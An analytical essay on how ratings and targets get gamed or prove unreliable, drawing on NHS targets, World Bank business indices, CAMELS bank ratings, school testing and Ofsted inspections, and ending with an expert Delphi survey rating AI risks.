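Success can also be a disadvantage if it raises next year's target. Bevan and Hood quote a saying about Soviet factories: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

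Managers who refuse to game a target may look worse than those who do, which gives honest managers a reason to game it too. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* found that hospitals became better at gaming a waiting-time target the longer it was in place. Senior managers' strategies may have mattered far more than the morals of front-line staff.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". Goodhart was writing about the money supply, which British governments used as a target to try to control inflation in the 1980s.

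A measure that works on old records may fail once people know that someone is watching it. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on deaths at each practice, applied to historical records, would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think that if he had known about the check and its threshold, he would probably have kept his numbers below it.

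In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. This claim, known as Campbell's law, covers harm to the work itself, such as the cancelled eye appointments, as well as the measure becoming less informative, which is the main concern of Goodhart's law.

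### Paying for what can be counted

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how a reward for measurable work can make an organisation worse even if everybody reports honestly. Suppose that a hospital manager divides his effort between shorter waits, t₁, and careful treatment, t₂, and that the value to patients is

value = 2√t₁ + 2√t₂

The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort on a task adds less than the one before. On a fixed salary, the manager puts in 8 units of effort and splits them equally between the two tasks, so the value is 4 + 4 = 8. The government then offers a bonus for shorter waits but not for careful treatment, which it can't measure. He now puts in 12 units, 50% more than before, but spends them all on waiting times, so the value to patients falls to 2√12, or about 6.9.

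In this invented example, a salary alone is better only if the manager would put in more than 6 units of effort without a bonus. At 4 units, the value would be 5.7, and a bonus would raise it. Long waits had been a chronic problem in the NHS for 40 years before the star ratings, so ministers had some reason to think too little effort was going into reducing them.

Bevan and Hood conclude from Holmström and Milgrom's model that neither a few good indicators nor many poor ones can prevent serious distortion. A few good indicators leave out too much, while people may be able to meet poor ones without doing the work properly. When much of a job is impossible to measure, weaker rewards for the measurable part may produce a better result.

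### A business index based on the law

In 2003 the World Bank published the first edition of Doing Business, which ranked countries on how easily a small or medium-sized company could operate there. Lawyers and other experts answered questions about a standard case, such as how long a certain kind of company would need to get a construction permit. The World Bank's *More about us* says that the project provided "objective measures" of regulation. The experts answered fairly factual questions, but these concerned what the law required rather than what usually happened.

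The World Bank also asks companies about their own experience in its Enterprise Surveys. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015) compared these surveys with Doing Business in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*. In an earlier study of Africa, *Deals Versus Rules*, Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett (2010) found that measures such as those in Doing Business were "virtually uncorrelated" with what firms reported. Differences between firms within a country were larger than differences between countries' averages.

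Suppose the law requires 180 days of paperwork for a warehouse permit. A company whose owner knows the minister gets the permit in ten days, while a company with no connections waits a year. An expert who answers "180 days" describes the law correctly but not what happened to either company. Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues call such arrangements "deals". They found that the gap between law and practice was larger where regulation was heavier, and that firms which avoided the official costs still paid to avoid them.

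The index had advantages. A standard case makes countries easier to compare, and a government can change a law more quickly than how officials behave. But better laws may not help businesses much if nobody applies them. *Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019) found only a weak link between rules and firms' experience, and it was weaker still where governments had little capacity to enforce the law. In the least capable states, stricter rules were associated with less compliance.

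The World Bank's Doing Business rankings also mattered enough to cause disputes. After one about Chile's position, the Bank commissioned an external audit in 2018. It suspended the index in 2020 because of irregularities in the data and ended it in September 2021. By then an outside law firm had reported that staff had altered data for several countries, including China, and that senior Bank leaders had pressured staff over China's ranking. One of those leaders rejected the findings. Because the suspected falsification happened inside the Bank, checking what governments reported would not have prevented it.

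The successor, Business Ready (B-READY), uses both kinds of source. According to the World Bank's *General Methodology*, experts answer questions about two of the index's three pillars, a country's regulations and its public services. The third, operational efficiency, relies mainly on surveys of firms, but the Bank asks experts about things firms rarely do, such as starting up or going bankrupt.

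This should make it harder for a government to improve its whole score by passing a law that nobody follows. Firms' answers are also imperfect evidence. A survey of existing companies leaves out people who never started one because the rules were too difficult, and a firm that gave up on a building permit has no waiting time to report.

The latest edition, the World Bank's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* (2025), came out at the end of December 2025 and covers 101 economies. On its *Business Ready 2025* page, the World Bank promises a fuller edition in 2026. *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025*, a summary by the organisation Macedonia2025, says that operational efficiency scores were on average 10% lower than regulation scores, and treats this as a gap between law and practice. I'm not convinced, because the two pillars contain different items. An average of 60 on regulation and 54 on operational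 efficiency might only mean that the second set of questions was harder. Comparing how countries rank on each pillar would be more informative.

### Bank examiners and bank accounts

American bank regulators can test their ratings against an unusually clear outcome, which is whether a bank fails. Examiners visit a bank and rate its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They also give it an overall rating, which is not simply the average of the six. The ratings are called CAMELS after the initials of the six components, and were called CAMEL before regulators added market risk in the 1990s. According to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), more than 8,500 institutions receive these confidential ratings.

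Regulators also have statistical models that calculate a bank's risk from its published accounts. In *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (1995), Cole and Gunther compared how well examiners' ratings and a model separated banks that later failed from banks that survived. The ratings began to lose their value about six months after an examination, and the model was usually more accurate for banks that examiners had not visited for more than two quarters. They published the comparison in a journal in 1998 as *Predicting Bank Failures*.

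The model scored every bank each quarter, while an examiner's rating stayed the same until the next visit, so the model used newer information. The finding therefore does not show that examiners misjudged the banks they had just seen. Cole and Gunther recommend the models as a complement to examinations.

Ratings can also look less accurate than they are because regulators act on them. If a bad rating forces a bank to raise capital and the bank then survives, the study will count the examiner's warning as a false alarm.

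Putting examiners' ratings into a model gives better evidence of what examiners contribute. Wheelock and Wilson (2005), in *The Contribution of On-Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model of Bank Failures*, estimated how the risk of failure changed over time and found that examiners' ratings helped to explain it. This suggests that the ratings contain some private information. An examiner can read loan files and question managers, and may learn about bad loans before the bank has to report them in its accounts.

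Statistical models have trouble with new dangers because a statistician can estimate how much a new kind of loan adds to the risk of failure only after enough banks have had problems with it, whereas an examiner can ask about it straight away. One way to judge a bank from its accounts is to predict the rating an examiner would give it, which is why the Federal Reserve called its monitoring system the "System for Estimating Examination Ratings".

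### Less room for the examiner

Despite this evidence, American regulators are trying to rely less on examiners' opinions, especially about management. The Federal Reserve revised its ratings for large financial institutions in November 2025. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) describes the revision as part of a wider shift in focus from procedures to material financial risk.

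In May 2026, the council that coordinates the regulators also proposed changes to CAMELS. GoWest's *FFIEC proposes first major CAMELS overhaul in 30 years* explains that examiners would no longer give management special consideration when setting a bank's overall rating, and would look at fewer aspects of management. They could still consider other factors in exceptional circumstances. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) reports that, under the new definition of an overall 3, inadequate risk management would justify that rating only if it resulted in material financial risk.

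Supporters of the proposal think management ratings are too subjective for the influence they have. Banking Dive quotes the commentator Stein, who says the management rating has recently been the most influential part of CAMELS although it is the "least grounded in objective financial data". Jonathan Gould, the head of one regulator, thinks the proposal does not go far enough. In the ABA Banking Journal (2026), he objects that the management rating has often repeated problems already covered by the other ratings. For example, bad loans would be counted twice if they lowered a bank's scores for both asset quality and management.

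The counterargument is that bad management often precedes poor financial results. Suppose a bank pays its staff large bonuses to lend to property developers and nobody checks the loans. Its profits may look excellent for two years, until the developers stop paying. An examiner who has to connect weak controls to a material financial risk could still lower the rating early, but the bank could more easily argue that no such risk existed yet.

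The public cannot easily judge which side is right because the ratings are confidential. Regulators could test this by removing the management score from old ratings and checking whether they would have predicted later failures less well. The result would be a better basis for the reform than how objective each rating looks. Comments on the proposal closed on 17 August 2026.

### Making scores harder to game or lobby

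Bevan and Hood suggest keeping some details of an assessment unpredictable. Drivers may know where a speed camera is without knowing whether it is switched on. A health regulator could similarly publish general standards in advance, randomly choose some items or dates to check, and reveal them afterwards. Choosing at random from a published list is fairer than using a secret formula like the one behind the 1970 hamlet scores, because managers know everything that might count and have a reason to do all of it well.

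Audits make falsifying data riskier. The NHS had no systematic audit of the figures behind its star ratings, although much of the data came from the trusts themselves. If auditors visited 10% of trusts at random each year and always detected falsification, a trust that falsified its figures for three years would have a 27% chance of being caught. If they visited 25% a year, the chance would be 58%. Someone else can also record the data, as the railway clerks did with the Post Office's errors. Neither method helps much with the first kind of gaming, because the eye hospital's appointment figures could be accurate.

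Inspectors can notice work that nobody counts, and staff may tell them about problems missing from the figures. Visits to hospitals and ambulance services uncovered some of the gaming in England. But inspectors' ratings can also conflict with the indicators, as the Care Quality Commission's did. Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, argue that strict targets reflect a lack of trust in professionals and may deepen it. They prefer that local providers, patients and central agencies agree on measures together. This may encourage honest reporting, but it also gives the people being measured more influence over the measure.

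Expert ratings without any targets are also open to pressure. People who want a better rating can flatter, threaten or pay the person who gives it. Under patronage in British India, some nominations sold for as much as £3,500, and one director of the East India Company found posts for nearly all of his nineteen children. At the World Bank, the staff who prepared Doing Business came under pressure from senior leaders. A bank can argue privately with its examiners for a better CAMELS rating, and because the rating is confidential, outsiders cannot see whether the argument worked.

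## Reforms in school evaluation

Before 1845, members of Boston's School Committee visited schools each year, questioned pupils aloud and formed an opinion of each school. The schoolmaster was present and could improve his school's rating by helping pupils who got stuck. Since then, school authorities in the United States and England have replaced opinions with test scores, returned to opinions and tried mixtures of the two.

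### Boston's surprise test

At the end of the 1845 school year, the examiners brought written examinations instead. Nobody in the schools expected this, according to a History News Network (2013) summary of the historian William Reese's work. Only the top classes took the tests, and they did badly. Reese's *The First Race to the Top* (2013) reports 17,216 correct answers out of a possible 57,873, or 30%.

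Horace Mann, the secretary of the state's Board of Education, argued that a written test was fairer because every pupil faced the same questions, the master could not interfere and anyone could read the answers afterwards. The 30% was hard to interpret because the papers were new and nobody knew what a good school would have scored. Comparing the schools with each other made more sense, although a school with excellent teachers could still come last if it was in a poor district.

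Mann also used the test to attack his opponents. Thirty-one Boston masters had publicly defended corporal punishment and oral teaching against him. According to Fig City News, a local news site, Mann and his allies wrote the test in secret and publicised the poor results, and a personal vendetta heavily influenced the exercise. Some masters lost their posts in the dispute that followed. Two clerks marking the same papers would probably have agreed on the scores, but people who expected the masters to fail had chosen the questions.

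### England pays by the pass

England went further in 1862 and tied school funding to the results. A royal commission had complained that inspectors paid too much attention to the older pupils, while many children left school without learning the basics. The Committee of Council on Education's *The 1862 Revised Code* allowed a school to earn eight shillings for each child over six who attended often enough. The school lost 2s 8d for each test in reading, writing or arithmetic that one of these children failed. A school with 50 such pupils could earn £20, and it lost £1 6s 8d if ten of them failed arithmetic.

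In *Payment by Results Revisited?*, Latham recalls that Robert Lowe, the minister responsible, assured Parliament that if education was not efficient, it would at least be cheap. The government's annual grant did fall, from about £813,000 in 1861 to £637,000 in 1865.

The poet Matthew Arnold, who worked as a school inspector, reported that teachers could get children through the reading test without teaching them to read. The children practised one book until they knew it by heart. Teachers also had little reason to spend time on history or geography, which at first earned no payment. Rapple (1991), in *Payment by Results (1862-1897)*, concludes that the system was narrow and restrictive and held back schools already in an appalling state.

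Much of the evidence against the scheme comes from inspectors and teachers, who had opposed it from the start. The statistics are inconclusive. *Innovative education financing modalities from 1862* (2015), a blog post, quotes a summary of research by Mitch, who found that educational inequalities between counties shrank during the 30 years of the policy. But without figures from before 1862, nobody can tell whether they were already shrinking.

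The government abandoned payment by results in stages. In 1882 it added a grant for schools that inspectors rated "fair", "good" or "excellent", which put an expert rating back into the formula. From 1890 inspectors tested only a sample of pupils and awarded a single grant at their discretion, taking discipline and organisation into account. The annual examination ended in 1895 and the scheme in 1897.

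### The luck of a small school

The United States tied test scores to consequences on a much larger scale. The No Child Left Behind Act, which President Bush signed in January 2002, required states to test pupils in reading and maths every year from about age 8 to 14, and once more in high school. Each school had to bring a growing share of its pupils up to the state's "proficient" level, reaching 100% by 2014. Schools that kept missing their targets had to offer transfers and tutoring, and could eventually lose their staff or management.

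The economists Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger had already warned that a school's average score varies a great deal by chance. In *Volatility in School Test Scores* (2002), they estimated that the margin of error for a typical primary school, with 68 pupils in a year group, ran from roughly the 25th to the 75th percentile of similar schools. Some of this variation comes from which children happen to be in a year group, and the rest from one-off events such as a flu outbreak or a dog barking outside during the test.

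Changes in a school's average score from one year to the next are even noisier, because chance affects the results of both year groups. If pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the chance difference between two groups of 68 has a variance of 2/68, or about 0.029. If schools' real improvements have a standard deviation of 0.1, their variance is 0.01, and only about a quarter of the variation in measured improvement is real.

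Prizes for the most improved schools therefore tend to go to small ones. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (2002), Kane and Staiger found that 28% of the smallest tenth of North Carolina's primary schools made the state's top 25 at some point in four years, compared with about 1% of the largest tenth. Small schools would have been just as overrepresented in a list of the worst.

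No Child Left Behind added to the problem by setting a target for each sizeable racial and income group as well as for the whole school. If a school has five groups and each has a 90% chance of meeting its target, the school has only a 59% chance of meeting all five, assuming the groups' results are independent, compared with 90% for a school with only one group.

### How value-added models work

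An average score also reflects what pupils knew before they arrived. Value-added models try to remove this by comparing each pupil with others who started from the same point. The basic equation is

score this year = a + b × score last year + c × background + teacher effect + error

where background covers facts such as family income and the error is everything else that affects one pupil's result. Regression estimates a, b and c from thousands of pupils. The model then predicts a score for each pupil and averages the gaps between actual and predicted scores for each teacher's class. The same method works for whole schools.

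Suppose the model predicts an average of 0.10 for a class of 25 and the class scores 0.30. The teacher's raw effect is 0.20, but part of that is probably luck, so statisticians usually shrink it towards zero. If true teacher effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the error for one pupil has a standard deviation of 0.6, the reliability is

0.15² / (0.15² + 0.6²/25) = 0.61

and the shrunken estimate is 0.61 × 0.20, or about 0.12. With two such classes the reliability would rise to 0.76. In practice it rises less, because a whole class can have a bad day together.

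The figure is fair to the teacher only if the model includes everything that made her pupils different. If the head always gives her the children whose parents are getting divorced, and the model doesn't account for divorce, she will look worse than she is. In 2010 the economist Jesse Rothstein showed that this problem could be serious. He found in North Carolina data that pupils' fifth-grade teachers predicted their progress in fourth grade. Fifth-grade teachers cannot affect what pupils learned the year before, so schools must have been sorting pupils in ways that simple models missed.

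Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2014), then checked teachers' value-added scores against how their pupils fared as adults, a check that is almost never available for school ratings. They linked school records for over a million children to tax data. Pupils whose teachers had higher value-added scores were more likely to go to college and earned more. They estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a single class's total lifetime income by about $250,000. Rothstein disputed whether they had fully accounted for how pupils are sorted among teachers. Even so, their findings are stronger evidence of validity than anyone has produced for a school inspection grade.

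### When scores rise faster than learning

A test contains only a sample of what pupils should know, so scores can mislead once teachers can predict the sample. Suppose maths consists of 200 skills and the state test always uses the same 40. A pupil knows 100 of the skills, including 20 of the tested ones, so she scores 50%. Her teacher then drills all 40 tested skills and drops some other topics, so she learns the other 20 tested skills but knows only 60 of the untested ones, down from 80. She now scores 100%, but still knows 100 skills.

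Daniel Koretz, a specialist in educational testing, calls this *score inflation*. Researchers can detect it by giving pupils a second test of the same subject that nobody has a reason to prepare for. Koretz and three colleagues did this in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), in an American district that had recently changed its test. Third-graders' maths scores dropped by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered within four years. After the recovery, the researchers gave the old test to a random sample of third-graders, who scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when the district still used it. Teachers had apparently switched from preparing pupils for the old test to preparing them for the new one.

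In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced its own statewide tests, with rewards and penalties for schools. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compared the results with those from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that samples pupils and has no consequences for their schools. In two years, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on the federal one. Maths scores rose on both, but roughly four times as much on the state test.

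A gap like this can arise without inflation, because the two tests may cover different material. But Kentucky had designed its tests partly to match the federal framework, so pupils who had learned that much more should have shown more of it on the federal test too.

The federal test also gives the best evidence on what No Child Left Behind achieved. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), Dee and Jacob compared states where school accountability was new with states that already had similar policies. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations. Eighth-grade maths scores also improved somewhat, particularly among low achievers, but fourth-grade reading scores did not. So high-stakes testing produced some real learning, although anyone relying on the states' own tests risked overestimating how much.

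The "proficient" threshold also encouraged schools to concentrate on pupils just below it. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) found that Chicago pupils in the middle of the range gained from the new rules, while the weakest fifth gained little or nothing. A school judged by its share of proficient pupils gets no credit for teaching a child who is far behind unless that child reaches proficiency.

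### What principals can tell

Most American teachers get their performance ratings from their school's principal. Jacob and Lefgren (2008), in *Can Principals Identify Effective Teachers?*, asked primary school principals in one western district to rate their teachers in confidence, then compared the ratings with value-added scores. The principals could generally pick out the best and worst teachers, but were much less able to distinguish among those in the middle 60% to 80%.

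*When Principals Rate Teachers* (2006), an earlier account of the study, reports that 69% of the teachers whom principals put in the top group for maths were also in the top group by value-added, compared with 26% expected from guessing. For reading, the figures were 52% and 14%. Value-added covers only test results, so the comparison leaves out other things a principal may care about, such as whether a teacher stops bullying. But the ratings predicted pupils' later progress better than teachers' experience and qualifications did, which American districts mostly use to set pay.

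Those principals knew that their answers would have no consequences. Kraft and Gilmour (2017), in *Revisiting the Widget Effect*, found that in the vast majority of 24 states that had reformed teacher evaluation, fewer than 1% of teachers officially got the lowest rating. When the researchers asked evaluators in one city for their private opinions, the evaluators considered more than three times as many teachers to be below "proficient" as they had officially rated that way. Perhaps they left these opinions out of the official ratings because a principal has to keep working with a teacher she has just failed.

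The Measures of Effective Teaching project, which the Gates Foundation funded, tested whether combining several sources would do better. From 2009 it collected classroom observations, pupil surveys and value-added scores for about 3,000 teachers. The project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) compares four ways of weighting these measures. The figures below are for middle-school English.

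| Weights: value-added / pupil survey / observation | Correlation with gains on state test | Correlation with gains on harder test | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 / 17 / 2 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 25 / 25 / 50 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

The researchers chose the first set of weights to predict gains on the state test, but it predicted them only slightly better than the second set did. It was also the least reliable, so teachers' scores would vary more from year to year. Equal weights were a little less accurate on the state test but much more reliable, and they did slightly better on a test that required pupils to reason and write. The state-test column also makes value-added look better than it is, because value-added scores come from the same kind of test.

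The project then had schools assign classes to teachers at random, so that no teacher could look good just because she had easier pupils. Teachers with higher combined scores in the previous year still produced larger gains, by about as much as the scores had predicted. Many pupils didn't stay with the teacher they were assigned, which weakens the test, but the result makes it hard to argue that the scores measured only which pupils a teacher had.

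### Why better ratings did not improve schools

While this research was under way, the federal government used grants and conditions to persuade nearly every state to adopt new teacher evaluations, often with several measures. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) used the fact that states adopted them at different times to estimate their effect on pupils. It found no effect on average, with estimates precise enough to rule out an improvement in test scores as small as 0.015 standard deviations. More rigorously designed systems did no better.

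Even accurate ratings might not raise average scores noticeably. Suppose teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a state replaces the worst 5% with average teachers. The worst 5% are about 2.06 standard deviations below average, so their pupils would gain 0.31. The average gain across all pupils would be 0.015. If the rating's reliability were 0.5, the state would dismiss some of the wrong people and the average gain would fall to 0.011. If principals also gave only 1% of teachers the lowest rating, it would fall to about 0.003.

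Schools can use ratings to decide which teachers to replace, but a good rating can also show a teacher what to change, though only if it comes with advice she can follow and time to practise. Value-added scores are poor at this because a teacher can't tell from a score of −0.1 whether she explains fractions badly or lets students talk in class. An observer can tell her, but many American principals had to observe every teacher several times a year on top of their existing work.

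Evaluation has worked better where a district used it seriously. Taylor and Tyler (2012), in *The Effect of Evaluation on Teacher Performance*, studied mid-career teachers in Cincinnati who went through a year of detailed observation, mostly by experienced teachers from other schools. Their pupils did better in maths in later years. In Washington, D.C., where low ratings led to dismissals, many weak teachers left and their replacements were usually better. Both cities changed more than how they measured teaching. Bleiberg and colleagues list several reasons why results like these didn't spread, including political opposition, limited capacity and the lack of extra pay to compensate teachers for less secure jobs.

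### Do two inspectors agree?

England had meanwhile relied mostly on inspectors' judgement. For most of its history, Ofsted published little about whether two inspectors would give the same school the same grade. *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017), Ofsted's first real test of this, covered one-day visits to schools already rated "good". Two inspectors independently decided whether each school was clearly still good or needed a full inspection, and they agreed in 22 of 24 schools.

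If the inspectors had decided at random, but called for full inspections as often as they actually did, they would have agreed on about 12 schools. Their actual agreement was therefore good, though with so few schools the true rate could be from about 74% to 98%. The decision was also easier than a normal grading, because it had two possible answers instead of four and an unsure inspector could ask for more evidence. Of the 11 schools that had a full inspection, four stayed "good" and one rose to "outstanding".

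Keeping the inspectors apart was difficult. Schools Week's *Ofsted double inspection pilot thwarted after inspectors spoke frequently* describes an earlier trial in seven schools, where two pairs produced a single shared verdict. In the main study, the researchers dropped one school because the lead inspector had influenced the other. The education magazine Tes points out that the schools were all larger-than-average primaries and the inspectors were all permanent Ofsted staff, although schools worried more about freelance inspectors. Ofsted warned against generalising from the results.

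The study supports collecting many pieces of evidence. Inspectors' judgments differed most after the first meeting with the school's leaders, which they interpreted differently, and converged as they saw lessons and talked to more people.

In *Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?* (2023), Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims used a much larger sample of over 30,000 inspections. They couldn't send two inspectors to one school, so they checked whether grades varied with who led the visit. Their *FAQs for Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?* (2023) reports that 36.4% of primary inspections led by women ended in one of the two lowest grades, compared with 33.1% of those led by men. There was no such difference in secondary schools. Permanent inspectors were harsher than freelancers in both primary and secondary schools.

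Ofsted doesn't assign inspectors at random, and it may send its permanent staff to schools where it expects trouble. FFT Education Datalab's *How do Ofsted inspection judgements vary between OIs and HMIs* (2023) allowed for some differences between schools but could not allow for everything Ofsted knew. It therefore concludes that its estimate of the gap between permanent and freelance inspectors' judgements is probably a little too large, but that assignment is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The relative gap was widest for "inadequate", the grade with the worst consequences.

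Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) defends accepting some disagreement between inspectors. It concedes that inspectors would agree more often if they used a list of yes-or-no questions, but argues that most people would not consider this a good way to judge education. That is a fair point about coverage, but it needs evidence that the extra judgement captures something real.

In *School quality ratings are weak predictors of students' achievement and well-being* (2021), von Stumm and colleagues compared schools' Ofsted grades with the exam results of 4,391 pupils. The grades explained 4% of the variation in results at 16, and about 1% after allowing for pupils' earlier attainment and family background. They were even weaker at predicting whether pupils were happy or enjoyed school.

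These percentages understate how well inspectors judge schools, because results vary widely among pupils in the same school. Suppose that, after those allowances, the school accounts for 10% of the variation in pupils' results. A grade that captured the school's effect perfectly could then explain no more than 10% of the variation, and a grade that explains 1% has a correlation of √0.1, or 0.32, with the school's real effect. Such a grade would still be a weak guide for a parent choosing between two schools, although grades are also supposed to cover things that exams do not.

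### From one word to a report card

These findings did not end the one-word grade. In January 2023 Ruth Perry, the head teacher of a primary school in Reading, took her own life after an inspection that was going to lower her school's grade from "outstanding" to "inadequate". Inspectors had rated most aspects of the school "good", but their judgement of leadership and safeguarding reduced the overall grade to the lowest level. A coroner found that the inspection had contributed to her death. The House of Commons Library's *Ofsted* (2024) describes the subsequent pressure from the coroner, MPs and the profession. The government ended the overall grade in September 2024, and report cards followed in November 2025.

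The reforms promised more detail than Ofsted's old inspections, which had provided little. Schools Week's *More schools get positive Ofsted scores after headline grades ditched* reports that 62% of schools inspected in three months of late 2024 got the same grade on all four judgements. Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 March 2026* shows that 73% of schools got a mixture of grades under the new framework. Yet Tes' *Revealed* (2026) puts the share with both strengths and weaknesses at only 5%. Both figures can be right, because a school with four "expected" grades and two "strong" ones has mixed grades but no weakness.

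Part of the increase is automatic, because a school with six grades on a five-level scale is more likely to get a mixture than one with four grades on a four-level scale, even if inspectors know nothing more about it. Newman, in *I represent hundreds of Ofsted inspectors*, welcomes the separation of achievement from teaching because a school with weak results can now get credit for good lessons. But 80% of schools got the same grade for both. The two grades should be related, since good teaching should raise results, but an inspector who has seen poor results may also judge the lessons more harshly.

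Jerrim and Bokhove warned in *Report card reforms run critical reliability risks* that the extra detail is of little use if the separate grades aren't reliable enough. If two teams agreed on any one area 80% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would give identical sets of six grades to only 26% of schools.

The new rule for awarding grades could add to the disagreement. Inspectors used to choose the level that fitted a school best, but an area must now meet every standard at a level to get that grade. Rigby, in *What we learned from four Ofsted report card inspections*, describes schools that met every description of "strong" except one and got "expected". If a level has ten standards and an inspector judges each correctly 95% of the time, a school that truly meets all ten has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting the grade, and two independent teams would agree about it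 only 52% of the time. A best-fit rule would treat this school more consistently, though schools near the border between two best-fit grades would have the same problem. Rigby thinks it is too early to say which rule produces more variation.

Ofsted now also has permanent staff lead every inspection, which should remove one source of inconsistency that Bokhove and colleagues found. But Newman, whose union represents these inspectors, says consistency is still an issue because other team members gather much of the evidence and their experience varies.

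### Checking the new grades

The first year's results have revived an old argument about what a grade should measure. Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports in *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?* that, across more than 3,000 inspections, schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to get low grades for achievement and for attendance and behaviour. This is to be expected if inspectors follow exam results, since poorer pupils get lower results on average. It is unfair to staff if grades are meant to show how well they teach, a problem that value-added models are designed to solve, but less unfair if grades are meant to tell parents how much the pupils have learned.

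Ofsted's *The ‘achievement’ grade, attainment data and schools in challenging circumstances* (2026) examines the same question in the first 921 schools to get report cards. These are only 4% of state schools, and they are not typical because Ofsted inspects weaker schools more often.

None of this tests whether two inspection teams would give a school the same report card, and the official evaluation isn't designed to test it either. In its terms of reference, Ofsted (2025) plans surveys and interviews with the schools, nurseries and colleges it inspects, and a final report in 2027. Ofsted announced interim findings in October 2026, and they are mostly favourable. For example, 81% of providers agreed that their report card accurately described what it was like to be a child there. But these are the opinions of people whose work is being judged, and a school could agree with its card even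 if a second team would have given it a different one.

Inspectors' opinions are more divided. *New Ofsted framework has increased our workload, say inspectors* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) describes a union survey of 115 permanent inspectors. About half thought the quality of inspections had improved. Three in five said the burden on them had grown, and tired inspectors may well be less consistent.

Ofsted could repeat its 2017 experiment with full inspections, secondary schools and all six grades. If 200 schools took part and teams agreed on 80% of the grades in a given area, the margin of error would be under six percentage points. However, a test that began now would partly measure a system that ministers are already rewriting, and the framework may change before the test is finished. Tes' *Powell* (2026) reports that Lucy Powell, the education secretary, told MPs in November that the consequences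 of inspection need to change. She also wants inspectors to recognise schools' circumstances differently. *Some Ofsted reforms could happen 'really quickly', says Oliver* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) quotes the chief inspector as expecting some changes soon and others in September 2027.

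## Expert and staff ratings of AI risk

People who rate the risks of AI have less evidence than Ofsted's inspectors, who can visit the schools they rate. Many of the dangers have never happened, and a few companies hold most of the evidence about them. Some ratings come from outside experts, who judge either the dangers or the companies, and others come from the companies' own staff.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

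In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-designed weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

The researchers emailed people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and let people volunteer through a public form. Experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. Of the 826 people invited through the database or a colleague's nomination, 163 completed the survey. Only nine participants said they worked for a leading AI company.

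Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 163 people were eligible to rate AI's lack of transparency but only 34 were eligible to rate environmental harm. People who study a risk may know the most about it, but they may also have chosen to study it because it worried them.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by September 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. The table shows two of the ten.

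| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

An expert who assigns 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points to the five severity levels gives a mean severity of 3.15 and puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%.

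The scale doesn't cover a loss of $50 billion, because the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot and left a gap below it. A bigger problem is the mismatch between the death and financial thresholds. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, which is close to the figure American regulators use, preventing a million deaths is worth $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert thinking about money could therefore give a much higher chance of catastrophe than one thinking about deaths, even if they expected the same future.

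Experts rated the risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
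| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

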